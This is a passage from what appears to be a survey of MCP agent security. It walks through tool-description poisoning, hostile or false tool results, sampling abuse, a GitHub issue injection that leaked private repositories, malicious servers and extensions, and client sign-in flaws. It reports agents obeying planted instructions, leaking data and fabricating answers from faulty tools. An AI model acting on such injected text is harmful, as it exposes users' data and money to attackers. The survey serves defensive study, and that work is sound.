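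Willison later named the combination the "lethal trifecta", and the protocol's maintainers took up the idea in a March post on tool annotations, the short labels that describe a tool's behaviour (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The post describes risk as a property of the whole session rather than of any single server. Annotations could help a host detect when all three elements are present. But a malicious server can label its tools falsely, so the maintainers advise relying on network controls or sandboxing where a guarantee is needed.

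The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete files or pay the wrong supplier may not need any private data or a way to send it. In his original post, Willison also gives a broader warning that covers these cases. He says that giving an agent tools that act for the user, while exposing it to untrusted input, lets attackers use those tools for their own purposes.

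### When influence becomes an attack

A tool description is supposed to influence the model. Its author wants the model to choose the tool for some tasks, avoid it for others, and fill in the arguments correctly. Much good documentation therefore contains instructions, so an instruction alone does not make a description poisoned.

Harmless tool descriptions also mention other tools, as shadowing attacks do. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner on 125 harmless descriptions, taken mostly from public servers. It wrongly flagged nine, six of which named a sibling tool. One, for instance, recommended a different tool for reading text files. A rule against mentioning other tools would remove useful guidance along with some attacks.

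Such guidance from one server can even cover the use of another server's tools. A November post by Model Context Protocol (2025) explains "server instructions", general advice from a server that the host may add to the model's standing instructions. One of its examples is a database server's advice to save exported data with a tool from the separate file server. GitHub (2025) added server instructions to its own MCP server to guide models through tasks that require several tools in a set order.

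The November post reports a small test of this kind of influence, in which two models reviewed the same code changes with and without instructions that recommended a three-step procedure. GPT-5-Mini followed the procedure in eight of ten sessions with the instructions and in two of ten without them. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in nine of ten sessions with the instructions and in all ten without them. Ten sessions per condition are too few for a precise estimate, but the GPT-5-Mini result suggests that a server's text can change an agent's behaviour considerably. In this test, the change was one that the user would welcome.

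A recommendation to use another tool for text files and a rule that redirects email are both instructions about a different tool. One difference between them is consent. A user who connects a file server presumably accepts its advice about reading files, but nobody who installs a calculator agrees to let it redirect their email. Few users have read either description, though, so actual consent is a poor guide. According to the March post on annotations, most applications treat installation as the sign of trust. If installing a tool meant consenting to everything in its description, Invariant Labs' calculator would have had permission to take the files.

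Relevance to the task is easier to judge from the text. Adding two numbers, for example, does not require an SSH key. But an attacker can invent a connection to the task, as in Microsoft's finance example, where the altered description presented the invoices as necessary for detecting fraud. Irrelevant text can also be harmless. The post on server instructions gives the example of a server that tells the model to talk like a pirate, which is bad practice but takes nothing from the user.

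An instruction to hide a step from the user is stronger evidence of bad intent, because an honest author has little reason to include one. Applications routinely keep honest tool descriptions out of view, so a description that users can't see is not suspicious in itself. But an attacker could leave out any request for secrecy and rely on users not looking, and the email would still go to the wrong person.

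A better test is whether the user would refuse if they understood what the instruction does and who benefits from it. If the instruction is irrelevant or concealed, that is evidence that they would. The user would accept the recommendation about text files, since it gets them a more suitable tool, but would refuse the redirected email even if the author stated the rule openly. A description that causes harm through an honest mistake is a bug, because there is no attacker.

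Promotional descriptions are harder to classify. *MCP-DPT* lists "preference manipulation", in which an author promotes a tool as the most accurate or as suitable for every task, so that the model overlooks safer or more appropriate ones. The maintainers advise against claims of superiority in server instructions, but such a claim may help the user if it is true. If the author knows the claim is false and the user gets worse results, it is reasonable to call it an attack, even if no data leaves the machine. Much ordinary advertising falls between these two cases.

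Whether a tool description is malicious may depend on facts that are not in it. A company might require its staff to copy every outgoing email to an archive address, and might include that rule in a tool's description. An attacker could write the same rule with a different address. Employees would follow the company's rule and refuse the attacker's, but a model that has only the text may be unable to tell who owns the address.

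## False or instructing tool results

An attacker can mislead an agent through a tool's results without changing the tool's description. A user or scanner can read the description before the agent starts work, but a result exists only after the agent has called the tool. A malicious server can also return accurate results for months before it returns a bad one.

### Commands and false facts

*When MCP Servers Attack* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight. The flight tool reserves the seat, but its reply also contains an instruction to book a particular hotel, which the user never requested. A tool result can also do harm without an instruction, by giving a false fact. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) describe an agent that must find which store had the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, but names the wrong store.

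*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that judge other models' work. An "instructive" attack gives the judge a command, while a "content" attack manipulates the material to change the verdict.

A filter that searches for commands may catch the hotel booking but not the false revenue figure, which contains no command. No filter that reads only the result could distinguish a false figure from a true one, because the text "Store A, $450,000" would be the same if Store A really had sold the most. Detecting the error requires information from outside the result, such as the original sales table.

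Some results are hard to classify. *When MCP Servers Attack* also describes a server that returns a genuine system log, followed by a note claiming that any security issues in the log are already resolved. The paper calls this "instruction injection", but the note is a false statement rather than an instruction. An agent that believed the note might tell the user that no security issues remained.

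### What agents do with false results

Tao and Yin measured the effect of false results by placing a program between the agent and its tools. The program altered what a tool returned but left the underlying tables unchanged, so an agent that checked could still find the right answer. They gave 118 data-analysis tasks to a GPT model in three agent frameworks. The agents succeeded in 92–99% of tasks when the results were accurate, and success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the program was active. In 14–26% of the runs with the program active, the agent never received an altered result, so the effect on agents that did receive one was probably larger.

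Checking helped when it produced accurate evidence. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the program altered only one result per task. Agents succeeded in 89% of tasks with a single attempt, and in all of them when they did the task twice and kept the second answer. Agents told to verify their first answer succeeded in only 90% by automatic scoring, although human graders found repeating the task and verifying the answer equally good on a sample of 20 tasks.

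A compromised tool can also return false results when an agent repeats its work. Tao and Yin ran a controlled comparison in which agents that had seen false evidence either started again or reviewed their work. The agents answered correctly in 95 of 96 runs when they were given accurate evidence the second time, but were wrong in all 96 when they were given the same false evidence again. The main experiments used tables of no more than 12 rows, so they provide little evidence of how easily an agent would find the right evidence in a company's database.

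Agents handle tools that fail visibly much better. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which studied faulty rather than hostile tools, agents that had retried a visibly failing call three or more times made up an answer in 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%. Agents fabricated mainly when they accepted partial data on first contact, without retrying or mentioning a problem, which the paper calls "silent ingestion".

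People who monitor an agent's quality can also miss false tool results. In *Sell Me This Stock*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations about investments with eight models, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the models made recommendations unsuited to the user's stated attitude to risk in 65–99% of turns. Their quality scores barely changed, because the standard measures rate a stock's general relevance, not its risk.

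### How a result shapes later calls

*When MCP Servers Attack* traces how a server's material moves through the agent's workflow. When the host starts, it reads its configuration file, launches the local servers and connects to the remote ones, so a local server's start-up code runs before the user has asked for anything. The host then retrieves the names and descriptions of each server and its tools, resources and prompt templates. If the user attaches a resource or template to a request, the server produces the contents and the host inserts them into the request.

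The model now begins to choose actions. In simplified form, the paper's account of this loop is

action(t) = M(D, C(t), Q)

C(t+1) = C(t) ∪ {action(t), result(t)}

Here M is the model, D the descriptions, Q the user's request with any attachments, and C(t) the record of calls and results before step t. The result of the third call is therefore part of the input to the fourth decision and every later one, unless the host trims the record. The result lasts even longer if the agent stores it in memory or passes it to another agent.

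The harmful call may go to a tool unconnected to the attacker. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to save a memo. The memo tool saves it and returns a reply containing an instruction to email the text to an outside address. The agent then uses a legitimate email tool to send it. Data can also pass between servers without any instruction. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* uses the term "context bleed" for information from one server that stays in the context and ends up in a request to another.

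### Feasibility tests

For *When MCP Servers Attack*, researchers at the National University of Singapore and Peking University built twelve malicious servers, one for each type of attack in their classification. Their tests used three hosts (Claude Desktop, Cursor and one they built with the open-source framework fast-agent) and five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested six servers on ten combinations of host and model, and another four, including the one that used resource contents, on the six combinations without Cursor. They ran each attack 15 times per combination, each time in a new conversation, and counted a run as successful if the server achieved its intended effect. The table shows seven of the twelve attacks.

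| Malicious material | When it enters | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Launch settings | The user copies them into the host's configuration | 100% |
| Start-up code | The host launches the server | 100% |
| Server name and description | The host retrieves the server's details | 94% |
| Tool description | The host retrieves the list of tools | 89.3% |
| Resource contents | The user attaches the resource | 67.8% |
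| Tool code | The agent calls the tool | 100% |
| Tool output | The host adds the result to the context | 100% |

The figure for tool output shows that a bad result can reach the user, but not that agents will always follow instructions in a result to take an action the user did not request. The study attributes the figure to hosts not filtering results and every model relaying the malicious content to the user. It tested each server separately, so it did not measure effects on other servers' tools. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

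Resource contents gave the most varied results of the seven. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack always succeeded in Claude Desktop but in only 13.3% of runs in the fast-agent host. Claude Desktop passes a resource to the model as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it into the user's message, and further experiments confirmed that this difference affected how the model interpreted planted instructions. Results in fast-agent also varied by model, as the attack always worked on GPT-4o and never on OpenAI's o3.

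The researchers then generated 120 malicious servers, ten of each type, and ran two open-source scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which mainly examines tool descriptions, flagged four servers, all with poisoned descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read a server's code and settings, found all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only two of the ten with malicious tool output. Each of its scans took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents.

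### Sampling

A protocol feature called sampling lets a server request text from the host's model. For example, a tool that summarizes files can send a file to the user's model and request three key points, so the tool's developer does not need to supply a model. The server writes the messages and may also write the system prompt, the standing instructions for that request. The host forwards the request to the model and returns the answer to the server. The protocol is designed to let the host review and change both the request and the answer.

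Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated three attacks on a coding assistant that it did not name. All three used a malicious server that offered to summarize code and did so:

- The server added a request for a story of about 1,000 words, at the user's expense. The assistant showed the user only the summary.
- The server had the model include a lasting instruction in its answer. The answer became part of the conversation, and the assistant replied to the user's next question in pirate speak.
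- The server had the model call a second tool, which wrote a file to the user's disk. The answer mentioned this, but in the middle of the summary, where the user was unlikely to notice it.

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but Unit 42 tested only one application and gives no success rates. It notes that the first attack stayed hidden because this assistant condensed tool output before displaying it, and that other hosts might show it in full.

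In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that attacks through sampling succeeded in 58.3% of tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% with GPT-4o and 72.1% with Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. They attribute this to the protocol, which lets a server label its own text as coming from the user and doesn't require hosts to show the difference. None of the three hosts they examined marked such text. Other researchers have paid less attention to sampling, and none of the three benchmarks compared in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* covers its abuse.

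The July 2026 revision began phasing out sampling. Model Context Protocol (2026) tells developers not to adopt it in new software, although hosts may support it until at least 28 July 2027. Servers can no longer send unsolicited requests, but they can still include a prompt for the model when they reply to a call.

The Agentic AI Foundation advises that servers call a model provider directly instead. The server's operator then pays for the generated text, and the server no longer sends prompts to the user's model through this channel, but it can still return any text as a tool result.

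### An honest server and a hostile issue

A tool can also return hostile text when nobody has tampered with it. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a demonstration by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner with the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. They set up an account with one public repository (a project's collection of files) and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions to an agent.

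The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4, read the hostile issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The leak included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many choose to allow all calls and stop watching.

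The usual test for upward propagation is whether the agent would have acted differently with an uncompromised tool. That test can't settle this case, because no attacker controlled the server. But the attacker did control part of what the tool supplied, and the agent would have kept the data private if that one issue had been missing. A better test is whether the agent would have acted differently if it had received the same result without the attacker's text. By that test, the attack did spread upward, through a tool that worked as its makers intended.

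The hostile issue reaches the model in much the same way as a malicious server's output. Both arrive as the result of a legitimate call, and both can redirect the agent's other tools. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison points out that this one server provided all three parts of his "lethal trifecta": private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

However, someone who posts an issue has less power than someone who runs the server. The poster cannot change tool descriptions, run code on the user's machine or see what the agent sends to its tools. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner therefore needed the agent to publish the data, whereas a malicious server could have collected it from a tool call.

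A user can disconnect a compromised server or go back to a trusted version, and pinning can reveal that the server has changed. In the GitHub case, there was no change to detect, and disconnecting the server would have deprived the user of a useful tool. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem alone by patching the server, and recommends restricting what the agent may do. One of its suggested rules limits an agent to a single repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories and would not protect a repository from instructions in its own issues. Invariant Labs has a commercial interest in the recommendation because it develops software that enforces such rules.

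A legitimate server can still reduce the damage. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one common kind of theft, but the scan doesn't look for private information such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

Defences aimed at planted instructions also do little to stop false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attacks using false data disguised as trusted data succeeded in up to 50% of tests, against defences that kept the success rate of planted instructions below 1%.

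### Tracing a result to a later action

Tao and Yin could link wrong answers to false tool results because they ran every task both with and without the alteration. Someone investigating a real incident has no clean run for comparison and has to work from records. These may show a database query, a message between agents and an email, each of which looks normal by itself.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, built a system called AScope to join such records together. It collects the agents' messages and tool calls, along with the operating system's record of processes, files and network connections. It matches the two by time and combines them into a graph, then searches for chains of events in which each depends on the one before. Each chain H receives the score

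Score(H) = Σ γ^(t_m − t_i) · w(e_i),

where w(e_i) is the risk of event i, t_i is when it happened, t_m is the time of the last event, and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Risk is higher for events that involve sensitive data or an untrusted destination. If γ were 0.9, an event ten time units before the end would count for about 35% of its full weight. A language model then examines the highest-scoring chains. It checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data went to an untrusted destination, and whether any component gained permissions it should not have.

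The researchers tested AScope on ten attack scenarios of their own, some of which began with a web page, a file or a fake agent rather than a tool. AScope identified 55 of the 72 attack components, with two false identifications, and reconstructed 13 of the 23 full attack paths, with three false ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.3% for components and 66.7% for paths. A model that applied the same rules to the raw logs without the graph scored only 21.9% on components, so most of the benefit came from connecting the events in a graph.

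Cai and colleagues then compared AScope with an existing detector, AlignmentCheck, on 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test set for prompt injection. The runs did not include operating system records. Both detectors caught 284 of the 288 runs in which an attack succeeded. AScope raised false alarms on 22.7% of the other runs, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Many of these alarms probably came from runs in which the agent read hostile instructions but did not carry them out.

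Even a complete record might not expose an attack that used only false data. If an agent pays a genuine invoice at a false exchange rate, the payment fits the user's request, goes to the right supplier and stays within the agent's permissions, so it would probably pass all three of AScope's checks.

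## Attacks through server and plugin code

Local MCP servers and editor extensions are ordinary programs that run with the permissions of the user's account. A malicious one can steal the user's files once it runs, without any help from the model. A poisoned tool description or false tool result does harm only if the model acts on it, and a model that is more resistant to manipulation might not.

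### Before the first tool call

To connect a local server, the user adds a launch command to the host's settings. The host runs that command before the client requests the list of tools, so the server's code runs before any of its text reaches the model.

Suppose the weather server in the Geneva example runs locally, and its author has added code that copies the user's saved passwords. The theft may be complete before the user asks a question. The server can still return an accurate forecast, and the model never receives a hostile instruction. The host's approval dialog does not prevent this because it covers tool calls, not what the server does on its own.

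The agent's permissions do not limit such a server either. A company might allow its agent only to look up the weather, but if the weather server runs unconfined on an employee's laptop, its code can read whatever the employee can. Tests of how well a model resists planted instructions do not measure this risk.

Attackers can also bypass the model as a first step towards controlling it. Hosts generally keep their settings in files in the user's account, which code with the user's permissions can read or change. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers published a compromised version of Nx Console, a code editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. It collected credentials for GitHub, Amazon's cloud service and others, and targeted the settings files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Nx team removed the compromised version within 11 minutes.

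The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes another campaign, in which packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, installed data-stealing malware on Windows and a backdoor on macOS. The packages also redirected AI agents' requests to services the attackers ran. Whoever answers those requests can influence what the agent does next, so such code may eventually affect the model's reasoning as well.

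### Fake tools for crypto exchanges

On 26 November 2026 the application-security company Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers on GitHub. Their makers had disguised them as tools for checking a wallet's trading volume and points on Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), neither server did anything until a user downloaded it and added it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

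Once the agent started the server on a Windows computer, the server fetched and ran malware. In Apiiro's isolated test, the server retrieved the malware about 18 seconds after launch, and the malware was running before the agent's first tool call. Apiiro found that the attack used neither planted instructions nor a flaw in the agents, so the theft would have gone ahead even if the model had refused every suspicious request.

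One part of the malware stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other applications. The other watched the clipboard and, when the user copied a cryptocurrency address, replaced it with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers. This resembles the redirected email in Invariant Labs' experiment, but it could work without an agent if the user pasted the address by hand.

Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at 16 November prices. The MCP servers may account for only a small part of this. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 live repositories in the whole operation, and those that weren't MCP servers were trading bots, wallet tools and similar programs. The $49,900 excludes whatever the attackers gained from stolen passwords and wallet keys. Apiiro published no count of victims.

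The attackers worked hard to make their repositories look popular. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which kept the projects looking active. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. The attackers published nothing through package registries, so registry scanners had nothing to examine. GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by the day of Apiiro's report, but the operation was still adding more two days later.

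A directory listing is weak evidence that an MCP server is safe. An earlier campaign copied a genuine server for the Oura ring, a health tracker, and added malware. Straiker, an AI security company, reports that the attackers submitted the copy to legitimate directories, including MCP Market, where it appeared among real community projects.

The model may contribute to such attacks before the server is installed. Island, which makes browsers for companies, tested whether AI assistants would lead users to malicious repositories from SmartLoader, the malware operation that also used the fake Oura server. Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all brought up such repositories without being given a link. Somebody still had to install the software, but users may take an assistant's suggestion of a tool as a sign that it is safe.

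Assistants can also install unsafe servers without an attacker's encouragement. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data. Those servers contain serious flaws that nobody is fixing.

### Trusted software that turned malicious

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the email service Postmark. It had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*. In version 1.0.16, its developer added code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The copied mail included password resets, invoices and internal memos.

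The security company Koi discovered the change and called it the first known case of a malicious MCP server in real use. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, repeated that description on 29 September. Techzine says the theft lasted months, which seems too long because BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* dates the forwarding from September 2025, the month of Koi's report. None of these accounts gives the number of stolen emails, and weekly download counts are a poor substitute because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

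The postmark-mcp update was a rug pull carried out in the server's code. It left even less evidence in the agent's records than Invariant Labs' email experiment, in which the attacker's address appeared among the arguments of the email call. The postmark-mcp server added the extra recipient after the agent had passed it the correct message and recipient, so a user who read every argument in every approval dialog would have found nothing wrong.

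In October 2026, attackers compromised a copy of the agent software itself. Users of the Cursor code editor can install Claude Code as an extension from Cursor's marketplace. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the marketplace distributed a modified version for about eleven hours on 29 October. Cursor stated that it did not come from Anthropic and that at most 5,000 users installed it. Anthropic published a clean replacement. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, said Claude Code might have installed the bad version by itself for anyone with automatic updates switched on.

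The added code ran when the editor started. It authorized the attackers' key for remote login, tried to open a connection that would let them into the machine, and set itself up to survive a restart. It also sent them a description of the machine, including the names of up to 40 settings that appeared to hold passwords or access keys. The attackers would have learned from the names which cloud services a developer used, but the code did not send the values in that first message.

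The backdoor probably failed on many of these machines. Cursor found that on most macOS and Windows computers, the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on remote login. Researchers had observed no further malware by 30 October, so the confirmed damage is limited to the changes on users' machines and the details sent to the attackers. However, a successful login could have exposed everything in the user's account.

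Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Cursor describes any interference with Claude's prompts or answers. The attackers controlled the software that assembles the model's context and used it to install a conventional backdoor. A September attack on MemOS, which gives agents a long-term memory, also used conventional methods. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that malicious versions of MemOS packages, including a plugin for the agent framework OpenClaw, stole developers' secrets. The theft did not require the memory plugin's ability to supply text to the model.

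### Flaws that let a server attack its host

An attacker who runs a remote server normally has no access to the user's machine, but a flaw in the client software can provide it. Several of these flaws have involved signing in, because a client connecting to a protected server has to get the login address from that server and then uses it.

In July 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-6514) in mcp-remote, a program that connects hosts built for local servers to remote ones. A malicious server could supply a login address that made the user's machine run a command.

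An almost identical problem appeared in OpenCode, a coding agent from the company Anomaly. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), OpenCode passed the address to Windows without ensuring that Windows would treat it only as an address. The attacker's command then ran with the developer's access. The flaw affected Windows and its built-in Linux environment, but not macOS or ordinary Linux. The attack required the developer to start the sign-in, not just have the server in the settings.

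Pillar Security, which found the flaw, proposed a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which looks somewhat high for an attack that requires a developer to sign in. Anomaly fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026, about a month after Pillar reported it privately, but described the fix as routine maintenance and published no security advisory. Because the flaw has no catalogue number, automated scanners do not flag vulnerable versions.

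Anomaly's reason was that servers chosen by the user are "outside our trust boundary". This is reasonable for local servers, which can already run arbitrary code. It is much weaker for remote ones, because a user who connects to a remote weather service has agreed to receive forecasts, not to let its operator run programs on their laptop. A server that deserved the user's trust at installation may also change hands later, because anyone who registers an expired domain can answer requests meant for its previous owner. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found expired domains among 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers.

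The official MCP developer kit for Python had a flaw that exposed credentials. Applications built with the kit can log in through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another service without handling the user's password. When such an application connects to an MCP server, the server specifies which login service to use. According to the maintainers' advisory, covered in The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), affected versions did not always check this information.

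A malicious server could therefore direct the application to a login service chosen by the attacker. The application would send its secret key there, along with the temporary codes that prove a login is genuine. The attacker could pass these to the real service and receive a valid access token. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test. The token had all the application's permissions, and the secret key would keep working until someone changed it.

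Some configurations require a person to approve the login, but the approval page was genuine, so the user would have had no reason to refuse. Others log in without anyone present. The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 for these and 6.5 where a person has to start the process.

The maintainers released fixes on 7 September 2026. For the unattended configurations, developers must install the update and also specify which login service the credentials belong to. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the official kit for TypeScript, another programming language, published five advisories on 20 October, and that three of the flaws also required developers to change their own code or settings as well as update. One flaw could send a client's replies to a different client. The flaws do not affect servers that run locally over standard input and output.

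In all of these sign-in attacks, the server deceives the client software rather than the model. The client accepts a false address or a false statement about where to log in, much as a model might accept a false exchange rate. Developers can fix the client with a definite rule, such as refusing any login service other than the expected one, but they have no comparable rule for which facts a model should accept.

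### Who may write the launch command

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, argued that MCP had a critical vulnerability in its basic design. The official developer kits start a local server by running whatever command the host's settings contain. An outsider who can change those settings can run any command on the machine. OX Security described this as an architectural decision by Anthropic, not a coding error, and estimated that it exposed up to 200,000 servers and software with more than 150 million downloads.

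The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let developers configure their own local server. They later ran commands on six live services of companies with paying customers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes them as saying they made more than 30 private disclosures, which led to ten catalogued vulnerabilities rated high or critical.

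Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended. According to PolicyLayer's *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE*, Anthropic called this way of starting servers a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. Several projects then fixed their own software, but the official kits stayed the same.

A program that starts other programs has to run a command, so the dispute is about who may write that command. On a personal computer, the user writes the settings and could run the same command directly, so an attacker gains nothing from the design alone. But if a public website lets visitors add their own MCP servers, a visitor's command runs on the company's machine. Smimite, who audited the MCP server of a security-management product in response to the report, concluded that the report's headline suggested a broader problem than the technical finding supports. The finding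 concerns launch settings from untrusted sources.

The figure of 200,000 servers should also be treated with caution. It appears to be an estimate, since PolicyLayer reports that OX Security identified about 7,000 publicly accessible servers. OX Security's results still show that many developers had not taken the precautions Anthropic expected of them. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents, goes further and argues that almost no real deployment gets its settings entirely from trusted sources. Many users copy settings from a server's installation page, as in one of the attacks in *When MCP Servers Attack*.

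### The breach at Mittwald

Mittwald, a German web hosting company, ran its own MCP server so that customers could manage their websites through AI assistants. In October 2026 an attacker found a flaw in the server and compromised 56 customer projects. Managing director Robert Meyer published a timeline on 7 November, which *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarizes in English.

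The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, then spent several days using the platform like an ordinary customer. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual activity on 4 November and switched the server off. Over the next few days Mittwald closed its control panel and remote access to customers' projects while outside specialists investigated.

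The flaw exposed session tokens, which prove to a service that a user has already logged in. Someone who steals a token needs neither the password nor a second login step. Each token gave the attacker the customer's rights, including access to every project the customer could open. Only customers who had used the MCP server were affected. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and found no sign that anyone had published customers' data. The company is telling each affected customer whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mittwald*).

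Mittwald had not explained the flaw by 13 November. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it might lie in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. A second attack, on the night before 12 November, used a different weakness in Mittwald's public website. The company found no evidence that this attack had reached internal systems.

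Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because sometimes only seconds passed between steps that would take a person much longer. Ordinary scripts can also work that fast, and according to Martin, Mittwald gave no immediate answer when asked to distinguish AI tools from scripts. Any AI involved would have been the attacker's, not one of the customers' assistants.

This is arguably upward propagation, because the attack began in the tool layer and ended with the attacker holding the authority of the user, who is at the top of the diagram. The attack was also possible only because customers had connected assistants to the server, so an account of how agents weaken their users' security would have to include it.

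But customers had already given that authority to the server so it could carry out their assistants' requests, and the attacker took it from there without moving up through the agent. Mittwald has not reported that the server sent anything hostile to an assistant or that any assistant behaved differently. The attack even seems to have come from the client's side, since the attacker was using a customer account. On the public facts, it was a breach of a web service that held valuable credentials, and it stopped at the server.

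A fuller account from Mittwald could change this. If the attacker could alter the server's replies as well as read its tokens, assistants connected between 27 October and 4 November may have received false data or instructions. Even then, the attack would count as upward propagation only if an assistant had acted on them.

The blockchain company Chainstack suffered a similar breach. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports that an MCP server in its development environment required no login and had full administrator rights over a group of machines. Stolen machine credentials later gave the attacker access to parts of the live system, including a database with customers' names and email addresses. Here too, the attacker relied on the server's permissions and did not have to mislead an assistant.

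### Which attacks travelled upward

None of the attacks below depended on a decision by the victim's model, so each counts as upward propagation only if something from a tool changed what the execution layer did.

| Case | Where it began | Highest layer affected | Known damage | Upward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake exchange servers | Server code | Tools, plus the user's machine | Up to about $49,900, shared with 34 other repositories; stolen data not counted | No |
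| postmark-mcp | Server code | Tools | Copies of users' emails; number unknown | No |
| Claude Code extension | The agent's own software | Execution | Backdoor code installed by at most 5,000 users | No |
| mcp-remote | Remote server's reply | Execution | None reported | Yes |
| OpenCode | Remote server's reply | Execution | None reported | Yes |
| MCP Python kit | Remote server's reply | Execution | None reported; theft shown in a test | Yes |
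| Launch settings (OX Security) | Host's settings | Execution | Researchers ran commands on six live services | Sometimes |
| Mittwald | Flaw in the server | Tools | 56 customer projects | No, on the public facts |

The negative answer is most debatable for the fake exchange servers, because the host started the malware. But the host was running the program the user had told it to run, as it would have with a legitimate server. The malicious code ran in the server's own process and in the programs it launched. If the malware had rewritten the host's settings, the answer would be yes.

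The Claude Code extension corrupted the execution layer, but the attack also began there. For Claude Code's users, the extension was the agent, and no tool beneath it was at fault. Someone who considers the extension a Cursor plugin could reasonably say that the attack moved up from the plugin into the editor.

An attack through launch settings counts as an upward attack when a server's supplier provides settings that make the host run a harmful command. If a visitor types the command into a website instead, the attack starts with user input and travels down, so it doesn't count.

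The three cases with a clear yes are all flaws that researchers reported, with no known victims, while attacks by criminals stayed in the layer where they began. One likely reason is that criminals who already have code on a machine can take passwords and money directly, so they have little to gain from influencing the model. Another is that security companies have decades of experience finding malware, whereas a misled agent may leave only a series of normal-looking calls. The absence of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used the upward route.

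The fake exchange servers, postmark-mcp and the Claude Code extension are ordinary supply-chain attacks in which the victim happens to use an agent. The operation behind the exchange servers also spread the same malware through trading bots, and a malicious email library could have copied messages in any program that used it. The Mittwald and Chainstack cases belong with conventional breaches of online services. Even the three flaws that count as upward propagation are familiar kinds of software error that developers can fix without changing the model.

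## How a compromise lasts and spreads to other agents

Removing a malicious server ends an attack only if nothing the server changed is still in use. By the time someone notices the server, the agent may have stored a false fact, altered its own settings or passed a request to another agent.

| How far the compromise reaches | Where the attacker's material stays | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The context | Starting a new conversation |
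| Later sessions | Memory, settings and instruction files | Finding and undoing each change |
| Other agents | Messages, shared tools and delegated tasks | Correcting every agent that acted on it |

A poisoned result stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. A new session starts with a fresh context, and using a model does not change it, so content from one session reaches the next only if software saves it and loads it again.

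### Memory, settings and instruction files

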